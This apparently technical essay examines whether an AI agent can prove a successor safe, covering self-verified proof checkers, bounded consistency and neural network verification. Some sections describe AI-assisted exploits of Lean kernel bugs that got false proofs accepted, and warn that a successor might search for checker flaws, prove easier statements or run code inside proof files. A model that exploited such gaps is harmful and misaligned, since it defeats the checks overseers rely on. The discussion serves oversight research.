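HOL Light is another theorem prover for higher-order logic, with a kernel of only about 400 lines. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out in 2006 to verify it in HOL Light itself. Since HOL cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, he proved two results close to it:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one more axiom, about the sizes of sets, proves that HOL is consistent.

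The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, a single basic object is enough. All the collections of functions built from that object are then finite, and any infinite set has room for a copy of them all.

With the axiom of infinity, a model of HOL needs room for an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL can prove that each of these sets exists, but not that any set is large enough to contain them all. Harrison's extra axiom asserts that such a set exists. ZFC proves this, since level ω + ω of the universe is large enough, so the axiom is modest by the standards of set theory.

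Neither result would let an agent that reasons in HOL verify an exact copy of itself. But Harrison was mostly worried about bugs in the code, and almost all the known ones in provers of this family involved renaming variables. For example, "some number y is different from x" is true of every number x. A program that substitutes y for x without first renaming the original y turns this into "some number y is different from y", which is false. Bugs like this lead to a contradiction even without the axiom of infinity, so the first result is enough to exclude them.

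Verifying a prover with itself is circular, because a bug in the prover could be what lets the proof succeed. As *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) puts it, if prover A verifies prover B, we have to trust A, even if A and B are the same program. Harrison's replies to the circularity were that it would be a strange coincidence if a bug nobody had ever noticed showed up in this one proof, and that HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, whose code is very different and so unlikely to contain the same bug.

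Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the code itself, and left out the rules for introducing definitions. He also knew that strings in OCaml, the programming language, could be altered after they were created, so a program could tamper with formulas that the kernel was supposed to protect.

*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added the rules for definitions and produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a language designed for verified programs. It also avoided Harrison's extra axiom by making it a condition of the theorem. In outline, the paper proved in HOL that if there is a universe of sets with certain properties, then everything the rules derive is valid in it. Gödel's theorem allows this because the result does not state that such a universe exists. If HOL could also prove that an infinite one exists, it would prove its own consistency.

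In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues (2025) completed this line of work with a verified clone of HOL Light. Their theorem covers the machine code that runs, and guarantees that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. They carried out the proof in HOL4, as CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* notes, so trusting the result still requires trusting HOL4. "Valid" here means true in every suitable universe of sets, and it is still an assumption that one exists.

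Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023) added a function to Candle's kernel that makes some calculations several orders of magnitude faster, and extended the soundness proof to cover it. They did this work in HOL4, whereas Milawa checks such changes itself, through its fidelity claims.

### Rocq and Lean

The proof assistants Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are based on type theory, in which a proof is a kind of program. To check a proof, they often have to decide whether two expressions are equal, which they do by running both.

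The MetaRocq project has verified a checker for a large part of Rocq's theory in Rocq itself. The main theorem is that the checker accepts exactly what the rules allow. To prove that the checker always finishes, the project assumes as an axiom that every expression that obeys the rules finishes running (normalisation).

If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove the normalisation axiom that MetaRocq assumes, because normalisation implies consistency and a consistent Rocq cannot prove its own consistency. If the rules allowed a proof of a contradiction, then by normalisation that proof would reduce to a simplest form in finitely many steps. But inspecting the rules shows that no proof of a contradiction has such a form. So MetaRocq, like Milawa, shows that a program is faithful to certain rules and assumes that those rules are sound.

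For Lean, this work is at an earlier stage. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) presents the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. The checker is written in Lean, so one can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official checker. When Carneiro announced it, he had taken only the first steps towards proving it correct. A separate proof already shows that Lean's theory is consistent, but it relies on ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, and Lean cannot prove that these assumptions hold.

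### Model polymorphism

The theorems about Candle and HOL Light imply that if HOL proves φ, then φ is true in some model inside HOL. This is not yet the form a parent agent needs, because the parent wants to conclude φ itself, which is about the world it acts in.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) presents a program for HOL4 that closes this gap. The program assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists and uses it to build a model of HOL. Given a sentence φ, it proves that φ has the same meaning in the model as outside it. Together with the soundness theorem, this yields "if HOL proves φ, then φ". The sentence φ must not mention the collection that serves as the model's universe, because the model cannot contain a copy of that collection.

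Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The simplest rule is to require a proof that the new version will not overwrite the file before the next replacement, and to check that the code that handles replacements has not changed. The designers then have to verify the proof checker and justify relying on its logic only once.

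It is harder to allow changes to the replacement code as well. By assuming one inaccessible cardinal, the designers can trust proofs in plain HOL, but not proofs that also assume an inaccessible cardinal. In general, trusting proofs that assume n inaccessible cardinals requires assuming n + 1. This is the same descent as in the tower of theories.

Fallenstein and Kumar avoid the descent with a method called model polymorphism. The system accepts a new version v only with a proof in HOL of the sentence

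for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v is safe for t updates.

("Safe for t updates" covers v and the later versions that it permits.) They prove that if HOL proves this sentence, then

for every t, if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, then v is safe for t updates.

The designers have checked the code of the initial system v₀ directly. If there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, any version that v₀ accepts is safe for t updates. The update from v₀ to that version adds one, so v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. This is the same statement that v₀ requires to be proved about its successors. A later version can use the same argument to justify the same general replacement rule, because the extra cardinal accounts for the extra update.

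Every version uses plain HOL, and nobody has to fix the number of updates in advance. The versions prove only the conditional sentence, so an observer who wants to conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates has to accept that, for every t, there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Parametric polymorphism had a similar countdown, but with an unknown number κ in place of the cardinals.

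Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reasoning tools but left building a self-modifying system for later. They also suggest a theorem prover that works like Milawa but requires a new checker to accept only true sentences, whereas Milawa requires it to accept only sentences the old checker could prove. Such a prover could adopt a successor with new axioms, which Milawa cannot do. They did not determine which requirement works better in practice.

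### Bugs in code and errors in axioms

The logic of a proof checker is sometimes wrong. Harrison mentions that early versions of HOL had a faulty rule for definitions. But the serious Lean faults that became known in 2026 were all in code, and people found several of them with the help of AI.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had worked on verifying HOL and Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture states that a certain simple procedure, applied repeatedly to any positive whole number, eventually reaches 1.) The proof was invalid, but *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog, reported that it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker.

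According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), Lean's kernel skipped a check on some definitions of nested data structures, which made it possible to prove anything. The checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they published a fix one hour later.

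Six days before that, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) describe it as less serious, because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

A third kernel bug involved hashes, short numbers that programs use to identify longer expressions. If two different expressions had the same hash, the kernel could treat them as equal. Running the official kernel again on the exported proof reproduced the mistake, as recorded in Lean's test "rec-missing-ih", so a second check by the same code adds very little assurance. Checkers that work out the relevant rule for themselves rejected the proof.

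Other faults lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short false proof that relied on a fault in one of Lean's functions for cutting up strings. The company came across the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These cases weaken Harrison's replies about circularity. A bug is unlikely to turn up in a particular proof by chance, but much more likely to if somebody is looking for it. Kumar's proof also shows that two independent checkers can fail at the same time even if they share no bug. A parent that accepts proofs from a highly capable successor must allow for a deliberate search for such failures.

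A soundness proof for the kernel would have excluded all three kernel bugs, but Lean's kernel does not have one yet. Even so, a proof about source code does not cover the software that runs it. A post on kirancodes.me (2026) describes a memory bug in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. If a program tried to read the largest possible number of bytes, the runtime's memory calculation overflowed and it allocated only 23 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug in a program written in Lean. Excluding such faults requires verifying the runtime too, as Davis and Myreen did for Milawa.

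## Whether limits on proof length remove the obstacle

A real successor runs for a finite time, so it can only produce proofs up to some length. Its parent may therefore not need Con(T′), which covers proofs of every length. A bounded consistency statement may be enough:

Con(T′, n): no proof in T′ with n or fewer symbols ends in 0 = 1.

As with logical inductors, such a statement is useful for a goal like "never do X". If the successor has proved in T′ that it will never do X, a parent that has proved Con(T′, n) for a large enough n knows that the successor will not do X in its first k steps. The required n is polynomial in k, because a proof in T′ can go through the k steps one at a time.

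### Checking every short proof

For a particular n, a finite search can determine whether Con(T′, n) is true. If it is, even a theory far weaker than T′ can prove it by checking that no string of n or fewer symbols is a proof of a contradiction in T′.

However, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, the number of strings to check grows exponentially with n. If proofs use 16 different symbols, there are about 10¹²⁰⁴ strings of 1,000 symbols. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ strings per second since the Big Bang would have checked every string of up to 29 symbols.

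A useful n is much larger. A processor that performs a billion steps per second performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year, and a proof that goes through every step needs at least that many symbols.

### The bounds of Friedman and Pudlák

A theory may have proofs of its own bounded consistency that are much shorter than those that check every string. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether their length could be polynomial in n, and Pavel Pudlák later showed that for many theories it can. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) states the two main results for consistent theories that contain a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time.

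- Friedman's lower bound: there is a number ε > 0 such that every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols.
- Pudlák's upper bound: if T is also finitely axiomatised and can code finite sequences of its objects, there is a polynomial p such that, for every n, T has a proof of Con(T, n) with at most p(n) symbols.

A polynomial upper bound also holds for PA and ZF. Pudlák tightened the bounds for a proof system that lets one name an object after proving that it exists. Up to constant factors, the lower bound in this system is n/(log n)², and the upper bound for finitely axiomatised theories is n.

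Con(T, n) has only about log n symbols, because we can write n in binary. Even this lower bound therefore makes the shortest proof exponentially long relative to the length of the sentence, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out.

The proof of the lower bound adapts Gödel's. Let D be the sentence "D has no proof in T with n or fewer symbols". If D had such a proof, T could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute D and make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, any proof of D has more than n symbols. T also has a short proof that if D had a proof with at most n symbols, T would contain a contradiction with at most m symbols, where m is polynomial in n. This gives a short proof in T that Con(T, m) implies D. If Con(T, m) had a proof with far fewer than n symbols, combining the two proofs would prove D in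 fewer than n symbols, contradicting the bound on proofs of D.

For the upper bound, Pudlák used partial truth definitions, as in the proof that PA proves each of its finite fragments consistent. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, so a truth definition for those formulas is enough. T can replace induction along the proof with n separate steps, so the method works for a finitely axiomatised theory such as NBG. The hard part is keeping the truth definition and the steps short. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can write out these proofs in polynomial time.

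For large n, a proof of polynomial length is much shorter than one of exponential length, but it can still be too long. For n = 3 × 10¹⁶, even a proof with n symbols would fill about 30 petabytes at one byte per symbol.

### Approving a copy

The truth definitions give a parent more than the consistency of its copy. For a fixed n, T can prove

if T proves φ in n or fewer symbols, then φ

and the proof is again polynomial in n and the length of φ. A parent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself that searches only for proofs of up to n symbols. Because this is a bounded form of the soundness schema, it works for any goal, including "the button will eventually be pressed".

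All the agents can keep the same axioms, but a copy's limit on proof length usually has to be lower than its parent's. Suppose that approving a copy with limit n takes a proof of 10n symbols. A parent that accepts proofs of up to 10¹⁸ symbols can then approve a copy with a limit of 10¹⁷, that copy can approve one with a limit of 10¹⁶, and the line ends after at most 18 generations. If the approval takes n² symbols, the limits fall much faster, to 10⁹, then about 32,000, then 178, then 13.

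The parent can't avoid this by giving its own proof to the copy, because it would then have to trust the copy's use of a proof longer than n. The known lower bounds don't rule out a proof slightly shorter than n, which would let the limit stay the same, but Pudlák's method doesn't guarantee one.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proofs

The parent would avoid most of this cost if one proof covered every limit n at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to this case. Let p(k) be any statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves the single sentence

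for every k, if T proves p(k) in f(k) or fewer symbols, then p(k).

Then there is a number K such that T proves "for every k > K, p(k)".

The function f must grow faster if T needs longer proofs to confirm that other proofs are valid. Critch estimates that in a well-designed system, the length of these proofs is proportional to the length of the proofs they confirm. In that case, any f that grows faster than log k is enough, including f(k) = k.

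Critch's proof follows that of Löb's theorem but counts symbols. It uses a formula L(k) that T proves equivalent to

if T proves L(k) in g(k) or fewer symbols, then p(k)

where g grows more slowly than f but faster than log k. Joining and checking proofs takes extra symbols, and the gap between g and f leaves room for them. With the assumption about p, T obtains one fixed proof that L(k) holds for every large k. To get L(k) for a particular k, T only has to substitute k, which adds about log k symbols. So for large k, L(k) has a proof within the limit g(k). T can prove this as well, and p(k) follows.

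Critch applied the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 but lowers the other player's by 2. Here the players are programs that can read each other's code. FairBot searches all proofs of up to k symbols and cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each search seems to depend on the other's result. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Let p(k) be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot when the limit is k". FairBot's code ensures that if p(k) has a proof within the limit, then p(k) is true, so by Critch's theorem T proves p(k) for every large k. The two programs need not be identical, unlike earlier programs that cooperated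 only with exact copies of themselves and would defect if the other's code had one extra comment.

Ahrenbach describes this as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that "leans into" Löb's theorem. It solves a problem of cooperation, because a proof that FairBot will cooperate makes FairBot cooperate. It doesn't solve the parent's problem, because a successor's proof that an action achieves G does not make G true.

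Critch's theorem prevents the parent from using one proof to cover every limit. If p(k) is 0 = 1 and f(k) = k, the sentence that T has to prove is "for every k, Con(T, k)", which is equivalent to Con(T). The theorem implies that if T proves this sentence, T is inconsistent. Pudlák remarks that Friedman's lower bound leads to the same conclusion. Given one proof of Con(T), we could prove each Con(T, n) by substituting n, which adds about log n symbols. For large n, this is fewer than the n^ε symbols that Friedman's bound requires. So the parent must fix the copy's limit in advance and construct a proof for that limit, rather than let the copy choose the limit after seeing the problem.

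### Successors with stronger axioms

A parent might want its successor to have an axiom that it lacks itself, and Con(T) is a natural candidate, since the designers presumably believe it. In 1986 Pudlák asked whether T has polynomial-length proofs of

Con(T + Con(T), n)

and conjectured that it does not. If he is right, the parent's proof must eventually be longer than n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

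Pudlák gives an indirect reason to believe the conjecture. If R has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of S, and S has such proofs for T, then R also has them for T. So if every theory had such proofs for the next stage of the tower, it would also have them for every later finite stage. That seems implausible, but Pudlák concedes that there is no formal evidence for the conjecture.

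The same question arises when we try to justify PA from a weak theory. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who accepts only a weak theory and cares only about contradictions of feasible length. If the conjectured lower bounds hold, any proof we could show her would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she might reasonably keep looking for longer ones.

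### Optimal proof systems

Jan Krajíček and Pudlák linked the problem to a question about a much simpler logic. A tautology is a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" that is true whatever truth values its variables have, such as "A or not A". A proof system for tautologies is a program that checks proofs in polynomial time and accepts proofs of every tautology and of nothing else. It is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system.

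Krajíček and Pudlák proved in 1989 that an optimal propositional proof system exists if and only if some consistent theory S has short proofs of Con(T, n), the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. The proofs must have length polynomial in n, and they must exist for every consistent theory T whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time. Joosten (2020) calls such an S a fast consistency prover in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*. For goals like "never do X" over a limited time, a parent agent that reasons in S could approve any successor that uses such a T, with proofs of polynomial length.

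To turn S into an optimal system, we count any proof in S that a formula is a tautology as a proof of that formula. For any other proof system Q, let T be a theory with the axiom that Q accepts only tautologies. If Q has a short proof of a formula A, then T has a short proof that A is a tautology. S can prove that if some truth values made A false, T could prove this by a short calculation, and so T would have a short proof of a contradiction. S also has a short proof that T has no short proof of a contradiction, so S has a short proof that A is a tautology.

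Pudlák's conjecture implies that no optimal system exists, because under the conjecture even a theory S that proves bounded consistency statements quickly would have no short proofs of the bounded consistency of S + Con(S). *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) distinguishes the conjecture from the non-existence of an optimal system. Non-existence guarantees only that for each theory S there is some consistent theory whose bounded consistency S cannot prove with short proofs, and this theory need not be S + Con(S).

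Either claim would imply that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a program can check a solution in polynomial time but no program can find one in polynomial time. A proof of the conjecture is therefore likely to be very hard.

### Whether AI settled the conjecture in 2026

AI systems resolved several old problems in complexity theory in 2026, but not Pudlák's conjecture. A proof of the conjecture would have settled P versus NP. On 24 November, Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but that P ≠ NP itself remained unproved. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) still listed P versus NP as open on 5 December.

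A refutation of the conjecture would not settle P versus NP, so whether it has been refuted must be checked separately. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, describes the existence of an optimal system as an open question. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions this question.

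The events of 2026 are also a reason to be cautious about conjectures that rest on general belief. The two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said roughly that a standard problem about logical formulas takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson then lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. Pudlák's conjecture makes a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it deserves less confidence.

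### Stronger successors that are cheap to approve

A theory can have short proofs of the bounded consistency of some stronger theories. Pavel Hrubeš showed that for every finitely axiomatised theory T of the kind in Pudlák's upper bound, there is a true universal sentence S such that T does not prove S but has polynomial-length proofs that T + S is consistent up to n. His sentence is artificial and refers to itself. Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example, the slow consistency statement for PA.

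Monroe gives a general criterion for such theories T. If a weak theory of arithmetic proves "Con(T) implies Con(T + A)", then T has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T + A, n). For example, let T be NBG and A be the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between those of the natural numbers and the real numbers. Gödel showed how to translate any contradiction in NBG plus this hypothesis into one in NBG alone. A parent that reasons in NBG can therefore approve a successor that assumes the hypothesis, even though NBG, if consistent, does not prove the hypothesis. The criterion does not apply when A is Con(T), because a sound T does not prove "Con(T) implies Con(T + Con(T))".

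The cost of proving Con(T′, n) thus depends mainly on how the successor's theory T′ compares with the parent's theory T:

| Successor's theory | Length of the parent's shortest proof |
| --- | --- |
| A theory that T proves consistent | About log n |
| T itself | At least n^ε and at most polynomial in n |
| T + A, where A meets Monroe's criterion | At most polynomial in n |
| T + Con(T) | At most exponential in n, and more than polynomial if Pudlák's conjecture is true |

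For n = 3 × 10¹⁶, the proof in the top row only has to substitute a 55-bit number into a theorem the parent already has.

All of this concerns consistency. A limit on proof length does not help a parent prove that a successor with a new axiom A is sound. The successor can prove A in one line by stating it, so if the parent could prove "if the successor proves A in n or fewer symbols, then A", it could also prove A, and A would not be new. For example, suppose a successor assumes the continuum hypothesis and has proved that it will never do X. A parent that reasons in NBG can establish that the successor will not do X in its first k steps, but it cannot infer the continuum hypothesis from the successor's proof of it.

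## Whether a learned successor can be verified by proof

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which are much harder to specify than a proof checker. A network consists of numerical weights, often many billions, and comes with no axioms. A parent could treat the network as a function to analyse, a source of statements to believe or a source of proofs to check, and would have to prove something different in each case.

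### The network as a finite function

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. In a simple network, each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

On a computer, each number has a fixed number of bits and the input has a maximum size, so the network has finitely many possible inputs. (If it makes random choices, we can count the random numbers as part of the input.) We can therefore check whether every output meets a condition that a program can test by running the network on every input. These calculations can be written out as a proof in even a weak theory of arithmetic, so the theory either proves or refutes that the condition always holds, and Gödel's theorems leave no question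 of this kind open.

The calculation can be far too long, though. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values.

Faster methods exploit the network's structure, but none is fast for every network unless P = NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed this for networks with ReLU units in *Reluplex* (2017). They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear inequalities leads to an output that satisfies others. The problem is therefore as hard as any whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

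Solutions are easy to check. Once we know which units output 0 and which pass on their total, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time.

The problem is hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Take the clause "A or B or not C", and let the inputs a, b and c be numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. One output of the network is

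1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 when a = b = 0 and c = 1, which is the only case where the clause is false, and 1 in every other case. To exclude fractions, the network also computes

ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a)

for a, and likewise for b and c. This is the distance from a to ½, so it equals ½ only if a is 0 or 1. Now do the same for a long list of clauses. An input that makes every clause output 1 and every distance ½ exists exactly when some choice of truth values makes all the clauses true, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

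### What verification programs can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. Researchers have compared programs for verifying networks in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Each task consists of a network, a precisely stated property and a time limit, and the limits for a set of related tasks can total at most six hours.

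The networks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and the networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. One property that Katz and colleagues had checked for ACAS Xu is that the network's score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold whenever another aircraft is distant and much slower. This covers a whole region of possible sensor readings. For image classifiers the usual property is local robustness, which means that no change of at most ε to each pixel of one given image alters the network's answer. It implies nothing about images that look different from that one.

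The size of the region matters as well as the number of weights. If the pixels can change only slightly, most units stay on the same side of zero and behave linearly.

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting into cases. A very small example shows how this works. Suppose we want to prove that

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1 for x between −1 and 1.

Each term is at most 1, so their sum is at most 2. Bounds that depend on x give a tighter result. In this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, and these bounds add up to 1. When such bounds are too loose, the program picks a unit and treats the cases where its total is positive or negative separately. Splitting on 50 units produces up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about 10¹⁵.

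A parent that acts only on proof could not simply rely on the competition's results. A program that reports a violation must produce an input that shows it, but an answer of "holds" counts as correct unless some program finds a valid counterexample. The parent would need a program that also outputs a proof when it answers "holds".

Many verification methods also assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the running one. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one program could prove a property and another could get credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules in 2026 to prevent this, but concede that an input very close to the limit may count as a counterexample on one computer and not on another.

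### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

If we understand how a network works, we may be able to prove something about it without checking every case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can find a model's exact accuracy by trying them all.

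A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. The network's attention mechanism, which decides how much each input counts, gives the most weight to the largest number, and the network then copies that number to the output. If we can bound the difference in weight for each pair of numbers, we don't have to run the network on every combination of four. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees of accuracy.

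The main difficulty was noise. A trained network matches its explanation only approximately, and a proof has to allow for all the small deviations adding up in the worst way. They probably don't, but showing this takes a longer proof.

Later studies extended the method to other tasks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Its proofs took 30% of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analysed a nonlinear layer that earlier proofs had handled by brute force. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and a guarantee of 95% accuracy doesn't identify which inputs lead to errors.

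### Statements without a theory

A parent usually wants a clever successor to teach it things it does not know, as well as to keep its outputs in a certain range. Suppose a network N takes a sentence of arithmetic as input and outputs "true" or "don't know". The parent would like to believe every sentence that N marks as true.

The sentences that N marks as true don't necessarily form a theory, because N may output "true" for A and for A → B but "don't know" for B. It may also output "true" for both a sentence and its negation. The soundness schema is about what a theory proves, so N has no such schema.

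The nearest equivalent is

if N outputs "true" for φ, then φ.

For any particular φ, the parent can compute N's output. If N outputs "don't know", the parent can prove the conditional, because its first half is false. If N outputs "true", the parent can prove the conditional exactly when it can prove φ. This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, but the result is equally disappointing, because the parent can vouch for a "true" output only when it could have proved φ itself.

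The parent could try to turn N into a theory whose axioms are all the sentences N marks as true. N accepts only inputs of limited length, so there are finitely many axioms. If the parent reasons in ZFC and can prove each of them, it can also prove the soundness schema for the resulting theory, as it can for a finite fragment of ZFC. However, the parent must first prove every one of these sentences, which is the work it wanted N to save.

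A single contradiction among the axioms would make the theory useless. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every finite list of sentences, whether the list is consistent. So even though N is a finite function, we can't always determine whether its statements are consistent with each other by running the network on every input.

### Proofs from an untrusted source

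The parent can avoid all these questions by asking the network for proofs and checking each one, as the machine with the button can with its helper. The parent can then be misled only if the axioms are unsound or the checker is faulty.

Mathematicians had to decide how much to trust such a source in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reported that about 45% of the papers came with some code for the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that one contained an argument with a sign error, and the other two used a construction that depended on it.

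None of the three withdrawn papers had been formalised. This is weak statistical evidence that formal proof prevents errors, since all three withdrawals go back to one error and a randomly chosen paper would probably have had no Lean code either. A better reason for confidence in formal proof is that a checker rejects any step that does not follow, which normally includes a step with the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. *OpenAI Math Collection* records OpenAI's own warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

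An error in an unformalised proof can also spread to results that depend on it. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November show the method at its best. Both concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by adding up products of its entries. Anthropic's model proved that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c, and OpenAI's model proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. The two proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a higher standard of certainty than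 journals normally require. A reader who accepts Lean's axioms and has read the formal statement can trust the result without knowing how either model was trained.

The checker's code still matters, as the false Collatz proof showed. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the system found several, and that the independent checker nanoda caught them all. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that Lean now also comes with a checker written by Claude, which Claude proved consistent on the assumption that a certain set theory is consistent.

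### Checking what the theorem says

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that it is the intended statement. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper.

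The comparison can be easy or hard, depending on the definitions. Another OpenAI result excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for mistakes. By contrast, the company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

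According to Xena, the existence of a proof is the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, like the one about Fermat, because no proof of a false statement would pass. It is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make a statement too easy, because a proof of the easier statement would pass too. A parent should worry most about statements that are too easy, since a successor searching for any acceptable proof will find those first.

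Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory when he tried to check it, and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because Lean files can contain programs that run during checking and could, for example, delete files. A successor can therefore affect the world through the proofs it sends, even if the parent rejects them all.

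### Whether training makes a difference

Löb's theorem may be a problem only for agents built from axioms, in which case a trained network would avoid it. Or the obstacle may come from the rule for accepting the successor's conclusions, however the successor was made. To test this, we can first change only the successor, and then only the rule.

Suppose the successor may take an action b once a checker has accepted a proof in T of b → G. A parent that reasons in T can approve this rule in advance only if it has the soundness schema of T for the statements b → G. The schema is the same whether the proof came from a trained network, a hand-written search program or a machine that prints random symbols, so Löb's theorem applies in the same way to each.

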